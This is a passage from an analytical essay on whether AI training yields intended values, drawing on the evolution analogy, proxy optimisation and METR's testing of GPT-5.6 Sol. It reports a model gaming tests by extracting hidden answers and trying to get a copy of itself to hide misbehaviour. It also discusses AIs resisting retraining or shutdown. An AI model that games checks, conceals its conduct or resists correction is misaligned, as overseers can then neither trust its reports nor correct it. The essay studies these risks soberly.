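The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out a more important difference. Our ancestors couldn't want inclusive fitness as such, since they lacked the concept. But AI systems learn from human writing early in training, so they probably have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness long before developers finish shaping their behaviour. Carlsmith grants that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, but he thinks having the concept so early makes the AI more likely to come to care about it.

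This weakens the comparison, because it gives a reason people don't pursue fitness that doesn't apply to AI. But an AI that has read human writing also has the concept of passing a test, so the company can't assume that its AI will care about working software just because it understands what that is.

Sotala, who thinks people still act on much the same desires as their ancestors, imagines a tribal warrior who is disgusted by modern life. We can still understand why he admires valour and prowess, and we enjoy them ourselves in sports and fiction. If he learned that he could win love, respect and power in our society by other means, he might decide it was not so horrible. Sotala infers that if an AI's drives carried over into new situations in the same way, we would generally still be happy with the result.

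This inference seems too quick. The warrior might come to approve of our society only because he shares our basic desires. Developers, by contrast, share an AI's desires only if its training has already gone well. An AI that wanted to pass tests could start editing the tests without any change in its basic desires, and its developers would still object.

#### Cannell's case for evolution as a success

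Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He measures success by something like the number of copies of a species' genes, and puts humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. By this standard, the process that made us intelligent succeeded very well, even though few people consciously pursue fitness. Cannell thinks Soares is like an engineer who criticises one detail of a design and ignores how well the whole performs. He adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or by ancestors of the elephant.

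Commenters object that selection favours a gene's relative frequency and not its total number of copies, an objection also made to Grace's proposal about existence. One also accuses Cannell of choosing his measure after seeing the result, arguing that no search could ever fail if we defined its goal as the most extreme thing it produced. Cannell answers that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humanity isn't a failure by any reasonable one. He adds that his critics can't cite our future extinction by AI as evidence, since that is what they are trying to prove.

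Cannell is right that a mind can score very well on a criterion it doesn't pursue. The company could get excellent software for years from an AI that only wants to pass tests. So the fourth step of the argument doesn't show that an AI will produce bad results.

But the human record is less reassuring than his figure suggests. For most of history, sex often led to children whether or not the couple wanted them, so the size of our population doesn't show what happens once people can easily separate the two. Birth rates have since fallen, though one commenter puts the world rate at 2.3 children per woman, still slightly above the level needed for a stable population. The missing ruins are also weak evidence, because no other species seems to have come close to building a city. That leaves humans as the only case, and it is too early to say where the fall in birth rates will lead.

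The same commenter points out that natural selection corrects errors, because groups that have more children will replace those that have fewer. A company's nearest equivalent is retraining its AI. But genes for wanting few children can't stop other genes from spreading, whereas an AI that wants to pass tests may have a reason to prevent its makers from changing what it wants.

#### Pope's case against the comparison

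Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities increased suddenly for reasons specific to evolution. Each generation of animals collectively goes through many billions of learning steps, but what they learn is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits. Once people could pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated far faster than genes could change. AI training already keeps what a system learns from one step to the next, so AI can't make a similar jump by starting to keep learning that was previously lost.

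A critic of Pope replied that explaining one episode in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence about everything else. By that standard, we would have to reject most arguments from comparable cases, since we can usually find a specific mechanism behind each case. The critic seems right. Pope's argument is a good reason not to expect a leap in ability just because humans had one, but the four-step argument is about what a mind ends up wanting and doesn't require a leap.

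Pope's other point, that developers can choose what a system learns from and which actions to reward, bears more directly on values. This control gives them an advantage over natural selection, but they can only reward what they can recognise. The company, for example, would have rewarded working software directly if it had known how.

#### The dispute over ice cream

Yudkowsky's favourite example contained a factual error. He had said that foragers had nothing that combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream, but a commenter pointed out that they had honey and animal fat. Ice cream is about 20 per cent sugar and 10 per cent fat, while honey is 82 per cent sugar. People prefer ice cream to a mixture of three parts honey and seven parts fat, even though the mixture would be about 25 per cent sugar and 70 per cent fat and would contain slightly more salt than ice cream.

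Yudkowsky conceded the point but replied that it made the analogy more meaningful. People like a food partly because it is frozen, which nothing obvious about the ancestral environment would have suggested. He concluded that it would have been almost impossible to predict what human taste buds like most by any simple method.

Another reader suggested that ice cream and cola appeal to people when cold because cold makes them taste less sweet. Both taste far too sweet when warm, so people may have evolved to reject foods that are too sweet, and cold would let them get the sugar without triggering the rejection. If this is correct, someone who understood human taste in detail might have predicted ice cream, but someone who knew only that selection favoured calories could not have.

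The exchange therefore supports the claim about prediction. If developers know only what they rewarded, they may be badly wrong about what their AI will like. But they can also study the AI and test it in new situations, which nobody could do with humans before ice cream existed. The exchange doesn't support the claim about exploiting errors, since someone who eats ice cream is eating something she likes.

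### Whether wanting something means pushing it to extremes

An AI could want something slightly different from what its makers intended without doing much harm. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, including one about how small that difference would have to be to avoid harm. People's values probably differ somewhat even after long reflection, so "human values" cover a range. If an AI's values fell within that range, a future it controlled might be no worse for you than one controlled by another person.

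Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile by imagining an AI whose values leave one thing out. An AI that didn't care about boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that we could call faces fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But systems that learn from photographs hardly ever make faces without noses. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a system that learns from many examples tends to make smaller mistakes.

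In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, omitting beauty from the proxy made the result 2.40 units worse than the best possible. If the proxy instead includes both but gives happiness a weight of 1.1 and beauty a weight of 0.9, the optimiser allocates 11 of its 20 units of budget to happiness and 9 to beauty. True utility is then about 6.63, compared with a best possible 6.64.

Suppose an AI's valuation of every possible outcome is within 5 points of its makers' valuation. The outcome it chooses can then be at most 10 points worse, by their standards, than the one they would have chosen, because it can overrate its own choice by at most 5 points and underrate theirs by at most 5. This limit holds only if the errors are small for every possible outcome, including outcomes unlike anything in training.

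Soares's reply to Grace is about those unusual outcomes. He agrees that AIs can learn what a face is, but says that if you ask for the most face-like thing possible, you get something that doesn't look much like a human face. Readers disagreed about whether this was a fair test. One noted that a system that generates faces will produce an ordinary one if you ask for a typical face. Another pointed out that someone who wants a really good essay wants the highest-quality one, not the most typical one. If an AI searches for whatever scores highest by its own standards, it may find one of the rare outcomes where those standards are badly wrong.

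The AI researcher Alex Turner denies that agents with values have to search in this way. He says he isn't looking for the relationship that would most strongly activate his concept of an awesome relationship. Similarly, the friend people most want isn't whatever would most strongly activate the part of the brain that detects potential friends. Turner might be drawn to a plan that scored extremely well on one of his values if he came across it, but he wouldn't look for a plan just because it would have that effect on him, and he expects never to find one.

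Turner also asks you to imagine a version of yourself who grew up finding scuttling spiders rewarding instead of small fluffy animals. He thinks the two of you would mostly get along, and could agree to have bunnies in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another. Neither of you would want to fill the whole galaxy with your favourite animal.

People's behaviour partly supports him. Many people like sugar for its own sake but limit how much they eat, so people don't necessarily maximise their terminal values. But superstimuli do attract people. After Yudkowsky gave up his claim about ice cream, he suggested the example of men scrolling through pornography instead. People who resist superstimuli usually do so because of their other desires, and an AI with only one strong desire would have no such competing reasons.

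Some training methods also create the kind of search that Turner says agents avoid, with one part of the system proposing actions and another scoring them. If developers stop correcting the scorer, the proposer can learn to suggest actions that score well without being good. This is the closest an AI comes to exploiting errors in its own values. It has a reason to stop and correct the scores if they are only its estimate of something else it wants, but not if high scores are what it wants.

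Grace gives another reason to doubt that AIs will push their goals to extremes. Always choosing the action that maximizes a utility function would take more computation than any physical system could manage, so real systems only approximate it, some much less closely than others. She imagines AIs that run Walmart profitably and make strategic plans, but don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because nobody designed them for that kind of behaviour. Goals can also be short-term. Someone who mainly wants to win the current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time making money to invest in better chess-playing.

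A commenter replies that if such systems vary at all, the more strongly goal-directed ones will prevail. Grace had already noted that buyers have reasons to want both more and less goal-directedness. A system that pursues a goal with more initiative saves its owner work, but causes more trouble if the owner described the goal badly. Her argument shows that a terminal value needn't lead to extremes, but not that developers will avoid building an AI whose values do.

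### Values that rule out actions

Carlsmith concedes more to Yudkowsky and Soares than Grace or Turner does. In an essay about how human-like an AI's motives have to be, he accepts that if an AI has long-term goals that aren't exactly right and pursues them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to us. He also thinks current methods may well produce AIs with strange motives. But he argues that we don't need an AI that we would trust to run the future. We need one that follows instructions and doesn't "go rogue", which includes resisting shutdown and seizing power. (He was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic when he wrote this, and says that he was speaking only for himself.)

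Carlsmith thinks the motives that matter most for this are about actions, not long-term outcomes. An agent who refuses to lie checks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies, so it may refuse to lie now even if this will lead it to tell five lies later. He thinks such motives can work despite some errors. An image classifier can usefully sort pictures of cats even if it is fooled by some odd images that wouldn't fool a person. Similarly, an AI's idea of "going rogue" could differ from ours in places, as long as the AI rejects the dangerous options it actually encounters.

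Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always see some benefit in using more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that an AI could see some benefit in taking power and still decide not to try, just as most people would like more money but don't rob banks. The AI may be fairly satisfied with its other options, dislike what it would have to do, or worry about what would happen if it failed. A slight wish for more would be decisive only if taking over had almost no downside for the AI, which Carlsmith thinks we shouldn't assume, especially for AIs of intermediate ability.

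An AI that follows instructions would also have an unusual relationship to its goals. Suppose its owner tells it to make money for a year. Making money is what following this instruction consists of, much as keeping quiet was the sleepless neighbour's way of being civil. The AI doesn't want the money for its own sake or as a means to something later. If the owner told it to stop, it would have no further reason to make money.

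Carlsmith admits that an AI that badly wants some outcome will look for ways around any rule that forbids the easiest route to it. If it refuses to lie, it may find a way to take over without lying, and the more routes there are, the more likely one of them breaks no rule it cares about. He therefore wants developers to limit what AIs can do as well as what they want. Even so, he says relying on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to reject power "seems extremely dangerous".

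### When an AI learns a means as an end

An AI can also acquire unintended values because people's choices reflect their plans as well as their tastes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she chose them only for her health, it should look for healthier kinds of ice cream. The assistant can't tell her reason from the choice alone. A common way of training AIs from people's choices assumes that people pick whatever is more rewarding in itself, so if Alice chose vegetables only for her health, the AI can come to treat eating them as one of her ends.

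Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. Their example has three states. In the waiting state, the AI gains and loses nothing. In the middle state, which is only a means to the goal, it loses 1 point per step, but it can stay as long as it likes or move to the goal, which is worth many points. After reaching the goal, it has to return to the waiting state, usually for a long time.

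Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Staying in the middle state loses 1 point per step, which is the worst possible result. Now suppose the AI has learned a proxy that is correct except that it gives the middle state 5 points instead of −1:

| What the AI does | True points per step | Proxy points per step |
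|---|---|---|
| Repeats the full cycle | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays in the middle state | −1 | 5 |

An AI that maximises the proxy will stay in the middle state for ever. With these numbers, it would do so even if the proxy gave the middle state only 1 point.

They make "slight" precise by distinguishing a state's reward, which it provides immediately, from its value, which also takes into account the rewards it can lead to. The proxy is a mixture of the two:

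proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Here β is the degree of confusion, which ranges from just above 0 to 1. In the example above, a β of about 0.021 is enough to keep the AI in the middle state. The paper proves that for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, the AI will stay there if the goal is worth enough and the wait is long enough.

This is consistent with the rule that small errors lead to small losses. A β of 0.021 raises the middle state's score by about 2 points, which is small compared with a goal worth 100 but large compared with the 0.97 points per step the AI could have earned.

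The example works only if the AI can't often revisit the states with high rewards but can often revisit some state that is useful as a means and has a low reward of its own. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems in more complex settings, but they have proved the result only for this example. They also say that their definition of confusion is probably too strict to fit real systems exactly.

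They do point to a similar case in a 2018 experiment, in which an AI learned to play Atari games from a learned reward function. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned reward was high when the AI climbed the ladder, and the AI stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute at first, then for longer. An AI that had learned to value these short successes might keep asking for one minute, because it would get no more reward once the patient was cured.

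Contraception fits the same pattern if we count births as the goal. A woman can't give birth again for many months, but a couple can have sex often, and selection gave people a desire for sex itself. A couple using contraception are then like an AI that stays in the middle state. If they don't want a baby, nobody loses anything by this, whereas the therapist's patient does lose something because he wanted to get well.

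### GPT-5.6 Sol and its testers

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had a problem much like the software company's when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It wanted to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

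The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. By cheating, METR means improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

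| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its evaluators used the score as a proxy for the ability to complete long tasks. The cheating weakened the connection between the two, so it was a failure by the evaluators' standards.

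We can't tell from this what the model valued. It may have wanted a high score, or wanted to finish the task and not cared how. It may have been trying to help and misjudged what the evaluators would allow. It may also have had no goal beyond the task and just repeated habits that training had rewarded. METR was testing what the model could do, not what it wanted, and believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

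OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This makes a misunderstanding less likely in those cases, since there is usually no point in hiding something you think is allowed. But it doesn't identify the model's goal, because the model would have had a reason to hide its methods whether its goal was to get high scores or to finish its tasks.

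METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of this.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* proposes a more general account of such behaviour. It reports that current AIs routinely do unintended things to score well, such as writing the expected answers to test cases directly into a program or downplaying problems with their work. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembling "fitness-seeking", its term for motives that centre on doing well in training and evaluations.

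If this account is right, a fitness-seeking AI would pursue something very close to the criterion by which developers shaped it, unlike people, who don't pursue the criterion by which selection shaped them. According to the four-step argument, training may fail to produce an AI that pursues the criterion used to train it. Even if training succeeds at this, the software company has a problem, because its criterion was only a proxy for what it wanted.

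Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks that when current AIs deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do so for reasons we can recognise, such as being helpful or completing a task, or perhaps because they have come to want survival or power for its own sake. He hasn't yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal, though he says this could change fast.

Researchers could test these explanations as we did with the soda drinker, by removing the consequences of an action one at a time. For example, they could give a model the same coding tasks but tell it that nobody will score the results and that a user needs the program to work. A model that cheated only to get a high score should then stop looking for the hidden tests. If it kept looking, passing tests might be a goal in itself for the model, or the behavior might be a habit.

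The experiment would work only if the model believed what the researchers told it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, so it might well suspect that it was still being scored. Researchers also can't settle the matter by asking the model, as they could with the soda drinker, because a model that wanted high scores might expect an honest answer to lower them.
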